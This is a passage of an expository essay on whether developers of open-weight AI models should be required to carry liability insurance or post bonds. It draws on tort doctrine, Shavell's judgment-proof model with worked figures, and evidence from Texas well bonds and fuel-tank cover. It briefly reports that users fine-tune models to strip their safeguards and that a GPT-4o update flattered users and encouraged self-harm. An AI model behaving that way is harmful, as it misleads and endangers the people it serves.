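# Compulsory insurance and financial assurance for developers of open-weight AI models

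## Open-weight developers and their ability to pay for harm

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify without going through the developer. The weights are numbers set during a long and expensive training process, and they determine how the model behaves. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers who share weights commonly withhold the training data or the full code, so the label overstates how much outsiders can see.

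Some legal scholars propose that AI developers be legally required to prove in advance that they could pay for the harm their models cause. This required proof is called financial assurance. Compulsory liability insurance covers claims by injured third parties, and the law requires it before an activity may take place. An assurance bond is money, or a guarantor's promise, that the developer provides in advance. The developer forfeits the bond if harm occurs or if it breaks a duty, and otherwise gets it back. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay up to a fixed sum on demand. A minimum-capital rule requires the developer to keep a set amount of its own funds in the business.

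A government could make any of these a condition of publishing weights, at least for models above some capability level, much as states require insurance to drive a car. Whether that would accomplish anything depends on what a developer would owe when a stranger uses its model to do harm, and on whether the developer has the money to pay.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Most leading commercial models run on computers their developers control. Customers use them through a website or an application programming interface (API) and don't receive the weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that this control lets a developer watch for suspicious queries, ask users to prove their age or profession before unlocking certain capabilities, detect attempts to train away the safeguards, and suspend anyone's access. The developer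 can also replace the model for every customer at once.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. If its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the public repository Hugging Face, had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version or take the files down, but it could not change or delete copies people had already downloaded.

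Developers that release a model's weights cannot recall them or supervise their use. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these developers can no longer observe or trace what people finally do with the model, and users can remove any marks that identify its output as machine-made. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which is hard to enforce against people it cannot see. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

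The developer also cannot rely on safeguards inside the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates them as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A user can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and hold that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model. A well-meaning user may also weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

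Openness has benefits. Ramakrishnan notes that research into the inner workings of models generally needs access to the weights, and that wide release may reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. The danger is also limited because running and fine-tuning the very largest models takes computing power and skill, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the misuse risk of those models mainly to well-resourced actors. For liability, though, timing matters most, because a developer has to do anything it plans to do to make those copies safe before release.

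### When the developer would owe damages

Suppose someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, harming patients. The attacker is liable, but the victims may never identify the attacker, or may find that the attacker has no assets, so they will look for someone else to sue, such as the model's developer.

In the United States, the most general claim available to victims is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that it covers open release whether or not the developer hoped to make money, because people owe a general duty of care to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm, including a duty not to carelessly equip criminals. Defendants have long argued that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the link between their carelessness and the injury. That defence fails where the likelihood of such a crime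 was one of the things that made the conduct careless. In 2008, for instance, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against thieves who might use it to kill. But courts also limit the duty to protect ordinary trade. A car dealer, for example, need not check that the buyer has a valid driving licence. The precedents do not settle whether publishing a powerful model is more like storing anthrax or selling cars.

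Victims must also prove that the harm would not have happened without this particular model. This can be harder with a downloaded model, which runs on the attacker's own machine and may leave no record that anyone else ever sees, than with a hosted model, which can leave logs with the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) similarly argues that the most irreversible form of openness may carry the least legal risk. However, choosing open release without adequate reason makes a finding of negligence more likely, which limits the reward. American courts have also relaxed the proof of causation where strict proof would have shut out a whole class of victims, most importantly in the asbestos cases.

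Negligence law does not cover some losses, however careless the developer was. As Nobel and colleagues explain, courts generally refuse claims for purely financial harm under the economic loss doctrine, and this could rule out claims for much of the damage from an online fraud. Blame can also shift to someone who modifies the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that negligently fine-tunes a developer's weights into a diagnostic tool, leading to a patient's misdiagnosis. The university may properly be liable, but in Ramakrishnan's view the original developer should not be unless it had some reason to distrust the university.

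Licences protect developers less than their wording suggests. Open-source licences almost universally offer the work "as is" and disclaim liability. But the limitation clause in the model licence that appears in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) rules out liability "to You", meaning the person who accepted the licence. A hospital patient harmed by the model never accepted the licence, so its terms do not bind the patient.

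The other route is product liability, which lets an injured person recover from the maker or seller of a defective product, in some cases without proving carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a trial court held in 2025 that Character Technologies' chatbot was one. The harder obstacle for open weights is that the doctrine covers only commercial sale or distribution. In Ramakrishnan's view, a company that gives weights away to help its other business arguably distributes them commercially. A developer without such a motive almost certainly does not. Courts could extend the doctrine to cover that developer, but they would then have trouble exempting a hobbyist who builds a small application on someone else's defective model.

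The European Union draws a similar line in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise places product liability under the directive on the businesses that deploy modified models. It is uncertain how far this protects the original publisher. Weights with use restrictions may not count as free and open-source software, and a large company that publishes weights to support its paid services would struggle to show that the release is non-commercial.

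### Whether openness is an excuse

A disagreement about whether giving a model away should count in the developer's favour underlies these doctrines. Bryan Choi, a law professor, thinks it should not. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that the assumed immunity for openness derives from charitable immunity, a discredited theory that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Donors must take care even if they mean well and do a great deal of public good. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, giving tainted food away rather than selling it makes no difference to liability. Legislatures later created limited safe harbours for donors, and Choi offers that history as a pattern for donated code.

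In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, divides responsibility among everyone who made a relevant choice, according to what each controls. The developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release; the repository for the origin and integrity of the files; the company that builds a product for what the system may do without human approval; and the user for deliberate misuse. If somebody runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the Drupal project is not to blame, but it does answer for how it handles reports of security flaws. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

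Buytaert and Choi are closer than they first appear. Buytaert holds the developer responsible for the decision to release a model, and accepts that if the model is dangerous enough, release could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control. Choi asks developers to take due care, which they can show they did. The two disagree about the harm caused when a downstream user turns a model's capability into an attack. Dividing responsibility by control makes the user liable for much of that harm, and the user is often the one party who cannot pay for it.

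An insurance mandate cannot settle whether developers are liable for strangers' misuse of their models, but its effect depends on the answer. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If courts decide that developers owe nothing for such misuse, their insurers will owe victims nothing either, and premiums will fall towards the cost of defending hopeless claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), one of the fullest cases for a mandate, makes few assumptions about the liability regime, but Trout has argued elsewhere that developers alone should be strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

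Whether a risk can be insured can also affect whether courts impose liability for it. Ramakrishnan cites California's Supreme Court, which refused to hold the makers of non-defective components liable for other companies' defective products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against such an open-ended risk. The developer of a general-purpose model can make a stronger version of this argument, since it can foresee even fewer of the model's uses. The argument would be weaker if insurers started selling such cover.

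US law has not settled whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does damage. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on the question, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

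### What the publishers of weights could pay

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examined whether AI developers could pay if a court found them liable. The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover losses in the low billions of dollars. A company that holds several might have coverage in the low tens of billions, and by Trout's estimate no company has more than $20 billion in coverage. Trout therefore took $20 billion as roughly the most that private insurers could pay on one firm's behalf, and asked which AI firms a judgment of that size would bankrupt. The actual harm from a released model could be far smaller or far larger than $20 billion.

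The table applies the test to four companies that have published weights, with Trout's figures, which date from the middle of 2025 or earlier.

| Kind of developer | Example | Means | After a $20 billion judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | Meta | Net assets and yearly revenue each in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Pays and carries on |
| Heavily funded startup | OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion; 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion | Survives if investors put in more money |
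| Startup with a very rich backer | xAI | Valuation of $80 billion; annualised revenue of about $100 million | Survives if the backer steps in |
| Smaller startup | Mistral | Valuation of about $6 billion; annualised revenue of about $30 million | Probably goes bankrupt |

Trout thought it extremely unlikely that such a judgment would leave Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft or Amazon unable to pay. For Mistral, however, $20 billion was more than 600 times a year's revenue and more than three times what investors thought the company was worth. A startup's valuation also overstates what it could pay, because most of its worth lies in algorithms, reputation and staff. Algorithms and reputation may fetch little in a bankruptcy sale, and staff can leave, especially easily in California, where noncompete clauses are void. The victims would share whatever was left. Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof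 when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The damages it cannot pay do not deter it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and xAI could pay. OpenAI probably lacked $20 billion in ready cash. It might have raised the money, or the judgment might have frightened its investors into selling. Trout considered xAI better protected because Elon Musk, whose fortune was then about $374 billion, backed it and because it controlled a very large supercomputer. Musk's fortune is a weak reason, since a company's creditors normally cannot claim a shareholder's private wealth unless the shareholder chooses to contribute it, and victims cannot count on that. Trout also could not tell whether xAI owned the supercomputer's chips or rented them.

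These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's revenue grew about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024, and a company growing that fast can move to a different row of the table in a couple of years. Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, with no way to predict which.

The exercise suggested, to Trout's surprise, that inability to pay is not the main distortion in the industry's incentives, because $20 billion is not very much compared with what most of the key players own. Trout also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident, because they care more about the race for market share. This seems right for the frontier of the industry as a whole, but it applies poorly to a rule about open weights, which would not cover companies that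 only host their models and could fall on publishers much poorer than any in the table.

Non-profits, universities and volunteer projects are the clearest examples of developers that may be unable to pay for harm. Nobel and colleagues observe that community-driven projects typically lack the reserves or insurance to get through a lawsuit, let alone pay a large judgment, and they warn that a badly drawn liability rule could suppress the non-commercial work that benefits society most. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, if insurers will not cover AI companies, the richest may be able to insure themselves while newer competitors cannot. A threshold that exempts weaker models would spare most small publishers, but not a university consortium that trained a powerful model.

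Victims abroad may be unable to collect damages from a Chinese laboratory even if it has the money to pay. China has embraced open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, and people all over the world download them. An American or European court can award damages against a laboratory in Hangzhou, but the victims can collect only from assets the court's order can reach. If the laboratory keeps nothing abroad and its home courts will not enforce the award, it is as judgment-proof towards those victims as a bankrupt startup.

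The insurance that developers already buy fills little of the gap. Trout describes three relevant kinds of policy. One covers professional errors by technology companies. Another covers general commercial liability and might pay if a product containing the model injured somebody. The third covers cyber incidents and would pay only in unusual cases. Few of these policies mention AI. Brokers still expect existing policies to cover most of the accidents so far, such as false statements by chatbots, unless insurers add many more AI exclusions.

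Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single error, so if the cap is $5 million and one data breach leads to fifty lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. If someone used a downloaded model to bring down a power grid, and a court held the developer responsible, the developer would probably have to pay from its own assets.

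## How limited assets weaken liability, and what compulsory cover changes

A developer that cannot pay a judgment leaves its victims without full compensation and has less reason to prevent the harm. Economists have studied this effect on prevention since the 1980s, and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School wrote the standard account. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how injurers behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two usual remedies.

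### Care, activity and the limit on what an injurer can lose

In the model, an injurer is anyone whose activity might hurt other people. The injurer can make an accident less likely by spending more money or effort on precautions. If x is the spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the harm it would cause, society's expected cost is x + p(x)L. The best level of care is the point at which one more dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

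An injurer with assets A cannot pay more than A, so it chooses x to minimise x + p(x) × min(L, A), where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If A is at least as large as L, the injurer and society are minimising the same sum, and liability leads to the right amount of care. If A is smaller, each precaution saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too few. In Shavell's illustration, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000.

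Limited assets distort both how carefully someone carries out an activity (the care level) and how much of it they do, if any (the activity level). An injurer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds its own expected cost, so if that cost leaves out part of the harm, it will do some things that are not worth their cost to society. Shavell imagines an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company has only a hundred million to lose.

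### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model, once published, could contribute to a single disaster costing $10 billion, and its developer would be liable for all of it, even if it had been careful. With no precautions, the chance of the disaster is 2%. Spending x million dollars on testing the model and filtering its training data reduces the chance to 0.02e^(−x/20), so each additional $14 million or so halves it.

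The first million dollars spent on care cuts the expected harm by nearly $10 million, and later millions cut it by less. Society's total expected cost is lowest when about $46 million is spent on care, which brings the risk down to 0.2%. That total is $66 million, made up of the $46 million of care and $20 million of remaining expected harm.

A developer with $500 million in assets faces the same choice, but it can never lose more than that amount, so the first $1 million it spends on care would reduce its expected loss by less than $500,000. It therefore spends nothing, and the risk stays at 2%. Its expected loss is $10 million, while society's is $200 million. In this example, a developer spends on care only if it has more than $1 billion in assets. One with $2 billion spends about $14 million, which lowers the risk to 1%.

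Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $10 billion, at a premium equal to what the insurer expects to pay out. If the insurer can see how much care the developer takes, each precaution lowers the premium by the expected harm it prevents. The developer then spends $46 million on care and $20 million on the premium. That is the best level of care for society, even though the developer is no richer than before.

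If the insurer cannot see how much care the developer takes, the premium is the same whatever the developer spends on care. The developer therefore spends nothing on it, and an insurer that expects this charges $200 million. Only releases worth more than $200 million to the developer go ahead.

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and both cost columns include spending on care. A developer publishes when the release is worth more to it than its own expected cost.

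| Situation | Spending on care | Chance of the disaster | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of $10 billion or more, no insurance | 46 | 0.2% | 66 | 66 |
| Assets of $500 million, no insurance | 0 | 2% | 10 | 200 |
| Assets of $2 billion, no insurance | 14 | 1% | 34 | 114 |
| Full insurance, insurer sees care | 46 | 0.2% | 66 | 66 |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot see care | 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 |

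The example assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. American claims over an open release would mostly be for negligence, and Shavell found that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under that rule, because a developer that takes the required care escapes liability altogether. If courts required $46 million of care in the example, any developer with more than about $3.7 billion would spend the full amount, whereas under strict liability it would need $10 billion at stake. A developer with $500 million would still spend nothing on care. Negligence also means that a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it would publish any model worth more than $46 million to it, even though the cost to society is $66 million.

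### Why thinly capitalised developers do not insure by choice

People usually buy insurance because a large loss would ruin them. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, use the example of a restaurant whose serving robot might drop hot plates on a customer. The owner can absorb a small claim and may want cover only for losses above, say, €100,000. Demand for cover rises with the size of the possible loss relative to the owner's assets.

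Once the possible loss exceeds those assets, an injurer also has a reason not to buy full cover, because part of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, that part is seven-tenths of the premium. An injurer that cares only about its average outcome never buys such a policy, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above some critical level. In the worked example, the developer with $500 million would have to spend $66 million on care and premium together to eliminate an expected loss of $10 million.

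The economic case for compulsion is that the injurers whose behaviour insurance would improve most are the least likely to want it. But Faure and Li conclude that compulsory cover for AI is justified only where an activity could cause serious damage and lead to insolvency, which rules out a general duty to insure every AI system. For example, a developer with $500 million can pay for the harm from a release that could do at most $1 million of damage, so liability already gives it the right incentives.

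### When the insurer cannot see the care

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. Full insurance does not make the developer with $500 million less careful, even if the insurer cannot observe its care, because the developer was already taking none. The insurance also stops releases worth between $10 million and $200 million, each of which would have cost society more than it brought in, so the mandate is an improvement in this case.

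The mandate has mixed effects on the developer with $2 billion. Without insurance, it spends $14 million on care because its own money is at stake. Full insurance removes that reason, so its spending falls to zero and the risk doubles from 1% to 2%. The mandate stops releases worth between $34 million and $114 million, which cost society more than they are worth. But it also stops releases worth between $114 million and $200 million, which were worth having, and makes every release worth more than $200 million more dangerous. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at risk, the utility might skip safety inspections or worker training that its insurer could not check.

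The effect of compulsory cover depends greatly on whether the law lets an injurer count its own assets towards the required sum. Most of the statutes Shavell examined for the 2005 paper do, so the injurer need only insure the shortfall and still loses everything it has in a disaster. If the developer with $2 billion buys about $8 billion of cover this way, it spends about $13 million on care and the risk is just over 1%, even if the insurer cannot observe its care. Its expected cost rises from $34 million to about $117 million, which matches the cost to society, so it publishes only what is worth publishing at that level of care. Nearly all the loss of care in the earlier case came from insuring losses the developer could have paid itself. Trout reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil similarly proposes that insurance for AI developers pay only after the company has exhausted its own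 assets.

Even this arrangement reduces care a little, because paying the premium leaves the developer with less to lose. The effect is largest for developers just rich enough to take care at all. A developer with $1.2 billion in assets would pay a premium of about $175 million, and its spending on care would fall from $3.6 million to about $0.5 million.

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an unpublished memo, describes how moral hazard might appear inside an AI laboratory. An insured laboratory might run shallower evaluations, test only for obvious attacks, choose safeguards that are easy to display but have little to do with the real danger, or launch riskier models sooner. The memo suggests three remedies from ordinary insurance: making policyholders pay part of each loss, charging careful ones less, and inspecting policyholders.

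Making the policyholder pay the first part of a loss, called a deductible, gives it only a weak incentive to prevent rare disasters. If the insurer in the example cannot see how much care the developer takes, a deductible produces no care until it exceeds $1 billion, and a developer with $500 million could not pay that. Trout argues that even small deductibles can have a large effect on behaviour in practice, but this is more plausible for frequent accidents than for a disaster with a 2% chance of happening. When a developer with few assets faces a rare and very large loss, its incentive to take care must come mainly from the other two remedies, and both depend on what the insurer can find out about that care.

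### Minimum capital, and the size of the requirement

A minimum-capital rule bars developers with less than a set amount of capital and leaves the others as they were, with their own money at stake and no insurer to cover their losses. This avoids moral hazard, but the rule makes developers more careful only if their owners respond by putting more money into the company. Under a $2 billion minimum, a developer with exactly $2 billion still spends $14 million on care, when the ideal is $46 million.

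The weakness of a minimum asset requirement is that it ignores what a release is worth and how willing the developer is to pay for its risk. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do up to several million dollars of damage, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 for that risk ought to be able to run the plant, but requiring $2 million of assets would exclude some of them. Likewise, a $10 billion minimum in the worked example would bar the developer with $500 million, even if its release were worth $300 million and it were willing to spend $66 million on care and insurance.

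For this reason the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, as Shavell proved in 2005. If a minimum equal to the harm is lowered slightly, the newly admitted developers have almost enough to pay in full, so they take almost the right care and do almost no extra damage, while those with worthwhile projects bring a real gain. Shavell also showed that a minimum is worth having only if the activity's average benefit to the people who might undertake it is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the example, the average release must be worth less than $200 million.

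If insurers can observe how careful developers are, the best insurance requirement is better than the best capital requirement, because it lets poorer developers take part and also makes them more careful. If insurers cannot observe care, insurance is better where precautions make little difference and the main aim is to discourage activities that are not worth their risk, while a capital requirement is better where most activities are worth doing but need care. If nearly every release is worth more than the harm it risks, even from a careless developer, the best capital requirement is zero, and compulsory full cover from insurers that cannot observe care makes things worse.

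These results apply to injurers who control how likely an accident is. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked the model for injurers who control how severe an accident is, and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy. An AI developer has some control over both likelihood and severity. Testing may make misuse less likely, and leaving a dangerous capability out of a model may limit the damage when misuse happens.

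A fixed requirement can also be too low or too high, because the law sets one sum for releases with very different risks. If the law requires only $2 billion of cover for the $10 billion disaster, even an insurer that can observe the developer's care will reward only $14 million of it. The developer's expected cost will be $34 million while society's is $114 million, so too many releases will go ahead. A requirement that is too high keeps out developers that cannot pay the premium, including some whose releases would be worthwhile.

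A business that cannot pay for full cover from its own assets can often borrow against the profits it expects, so Shavell thinks requiring full cover suits firms better than individuals, provided insurers can observe how careful the policyholder is. A university or a volunteer project usually cannot borrow this way, because the benefits of its model go to other people. It is like a poor driver who would gain a great deal from driving but cannot afford the insurance.

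### What changes when all the care comes before publication

Most insurance is designed for continuing activities. A driver who has an accident pays more the next year and may drive more slowly, and a factory that fails an inspection can install new equipment. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a higher premium cannot make the downloaded copies safer. It can only affect the developer's next release, or small things such as how quickly the developer publishes warnings and corrected versions.

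So the insurer has most of its influence over care before publication. One advantage is that it doesn't have to monitor the developer's care for years afterwards, because almost everything that matters has already happened and may have left records. But the insurer has to judge from those records how likely harm is over the whole life of the model. The row of the table that applies depends on how well it can do this.

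In the model, A is also the money available when the claim arrives, which may be years after the release. A developer with $2 billion at release may have spent it or paid it out to shareholders by then. If the developer expects to do so, it will take only as much care as if the money were already gone.

A driver who pays an insurance premium also decides how much to drive. The publisher of an open-weight model decides only whether to release it, and other people, who pay no premium, then decide how much to use it and for what. A mandate on publishers can therefore reduce the number of dangerous releases but not the amount of dangerous use that follows each one. Publishers can also respond by keeping the weights private and selling access to the model, so their decision depends on how much more an open release is worth to them than a hosted one.

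Shavell's measure of social welfare counts only what the injurer itself gains from the activity. This is the most awkward assumption for open weights, because a developer that gives a model away keeps little of the benefit. Suppose a release is worth $30 million to its developer and $300 million to everyone else. Under compulsory cover, even with an insurer that can observe care perfectly, the developer faces a cost of $66 million and does not release the model, though society would have gained $264 million. Without the mandate, a developer with $500 million in assets would have released it, at an expected cost to itself of $10 million. Its limited assets would have acted as an unintended subsidy for a public good, though a poorly targeted one, since releases that benefit hardly anyone receive the same subsidy.

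Compulsory cover also cannot fill gaps in liability. If victims could win only a quarter of the cases in which the model caused the harm, the expected payments of the developer and its insurer would be a quarter of the full amount. In the example, a developer with perfect insurance would then spend about $18 million on care, the same as one with unlimited assets, and the risk would be 0.8%. A mandate can make a poor developer as careful as a rich one, but both may still take too little care if the law does not hold them liable for most of the harm.

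In one respect, the theory supports financial requirements for developers of open-weight models. Shavell notes that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can choose a safer product or pay less for a dangerous one. The victims of an attack made with a downloaded model have usually bought nothing from the developer, so this market pressure doesn't protect them.

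### Whether thin assets are the main distortion

Trout accepts Shavell's logic and cites strong evidence of the effect in environmental liability, but doubts that it explains much about leading AI companies. In Shavell's model, an injurer cares only about the money it has now. This leaves out future profits, the privileges a firm loses in bankruptcy, and everything people value besides money.

Expected future profits can make a company with limited assets more careful. Suppose the developer with $500 million also expects future profits with a present value of $3 billion, all of which its owners would lose if a judgment destroyed the company. It would then act as if it had $3.5 billion at stake, spend about $25 million on care and reduce the risk to below 0.6%. Fewer people would be harmed, but victims would be no better compensated, because a court cannot award them profits the company never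 earns.

A company's efforts to survive can also make it more careless than Shavell's model predicts. Trout draws on the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who distinguish failure caused by a lawsuit from failure caused by poor profits. If a firm is much more likely to fail because of poor profits, each dollar it spends on safety increases that risk. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, since they lose money quickly and must keep growing to retain their investors.

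Trout argues that competition makes this worse. In 2025 investors valued the leading startups at between about 30 and 800 times their yearly revenue, which makes sense only if they expected the winners to take a very large market. Companies in such a race work on faults their customers notice, such as chatbots that make things up, because fixing them brings in business, while preventing a rare catastrophe brings in very little. Much safety research also helps rivals that did not pay for it, and one company's disaster could damage every company's reputation, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

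Trout's evidence for this neglect includes press reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence supports the view that companies underinvest in preventing catastrophes, but it does not show how much of the shortfall comes from racing and how much from limited liability. Trout does not try to measure either, so the ranking rests on judgment.

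Trout also argues that startup founders tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk, and that the one who moves fastest may well be the one who most underestimates the danger. Underestimating the risk tenfold has the same effect on care as having a tenth of the money. In the worked example, a developer whose founder makes this mistake spends nothing on care, even with $10 billion at stake.

A capital requirement doesn't make an overconfident founder more careful, because the founder already has plenty at stake and doesn't expect to lose it. If an insurer can observe the developer's care and estimates the risk correctly, it charges for the real danger whatever the founder believes, which brings spending on care back to $46 million. Insurers also have no stake in which company wins the race. Trout therefore still favours compulsory insurance for frontier developers, though mainly to correct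 racing and overconfidence. The argument depends on insurers judging the risk better than the people who built the model. Trout admits that insurers also lack data on AI accidents, but expects them to pay more attention to rare disasters than developers do.

The older theory is easier to defend for a rule about publishing weights, because many publishers are much poorer than the companies behind Trout's doubts. Even Trout expects insurance to reduce the problem reliably for smaller developers. Volunteer projects and university groups have no future profits to protect and no investors demanding growth, so two of the forces that complicate Shavell's model are weak or absent. Their members may care a great deal about their reputations and about not hurting people, and the model leaves out both motives. But the threat of damages gives them little extra reason to be careful, as Shavell predicts.

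Limited assets also restrict what a mandate can achieve. A group with $5 million cannot pay the $66 million that care and insurance cost together in the worked example, let alone the $200 million an insurer would charge if it could not observe how much care the group took. Unless a sponsor paid, the mandate would stop the group from publishing the model. That would be a good result only if the harm the model risked outweighed its value to the world, but the premium reflects only the harm.

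## What proof-of-payment rules did in oil, fuel storage and driving

Shavell's theory predicts that a financial requirement will push some injurers out of an activity. Those who stay should take more care if their insurer can observe how careful they are, and may take less if the insurer cannot. Economists have tested these predictions on oil wells, fuel tanks and cars, where governments introduced requirements on known dates and kept records of accidents.

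### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

An oil or gas well can pollute groundwater long after it stops producing, so its owner has to plug it with cement. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state pays to plug it. Many Texas producers are small enough to be tempted to avoid the cost this way. Around 2000, four-fifths of the state's producers had yearly revenue below about $1 million.

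In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit its own assets with the state or buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, for environmental costs left behind if the producer went bankrupt. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premium on the producer's ability to cover these costs and its safety record.

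Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Producers could not choose their renewal month, so some had to have bonds before otherwise similar ones did.

According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, the yearly exit rate among the smallest fifth of producers rose from 16.5% to 28.3% when the rule took effect, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Output among the smallest four-fifths fell by about 5% as firms came under the rule. Small producers also gave up leases, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

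Pollution fell too. Departing firms abandoned a combined 16 or so wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active rigs. The American Economic Association notes that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, since large firms already had enough assets at risk to give them a reason to be careful.

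The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on exits and output because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to use statewide totals. To check whether something else had made Texas wells safer at the same time, Boomhower reviewed the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002, which were mainly procedural, and compared Texas with Louisiana. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas still fell by about half. The same comparison gave only an imprecise estimate for small firms' output, ranging from a 17% fall to a 3% rise.

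Texas lost little when oil production moved from small companies to large ones, because their oil is much the same. A rule that stopped a university from publishing a model might do more harm, because a large company's model would not necessarily serve the same users.

Despite the bonds, Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells with no established owner in May 2025, more than two decades after the law, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The Tribune also reported that the state would begin enforcing new plugging rules in September 2027. Part of the problem is that the bonds are small. In Texas the amount depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that see little reason to plug their wells just to recover a tiny bond, and go bankrupt instead.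 Utah has since changed its formula so that companies must post more if they have more low-producing or at-risk wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

### Private insurance and state funds for fuel tanks

Most filling stations keep fuel in underground tanks, and steel tanks corrode and leak. US federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, either from a private insurer or from a state-run fund. The state funds got most of their money from fuel taxes and charged every owner the same fee, typically $100 per tank per year, whatever the tank's age, condition or design.

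By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan, Illinois and neighbouring Indiana from 1990 to 2003.

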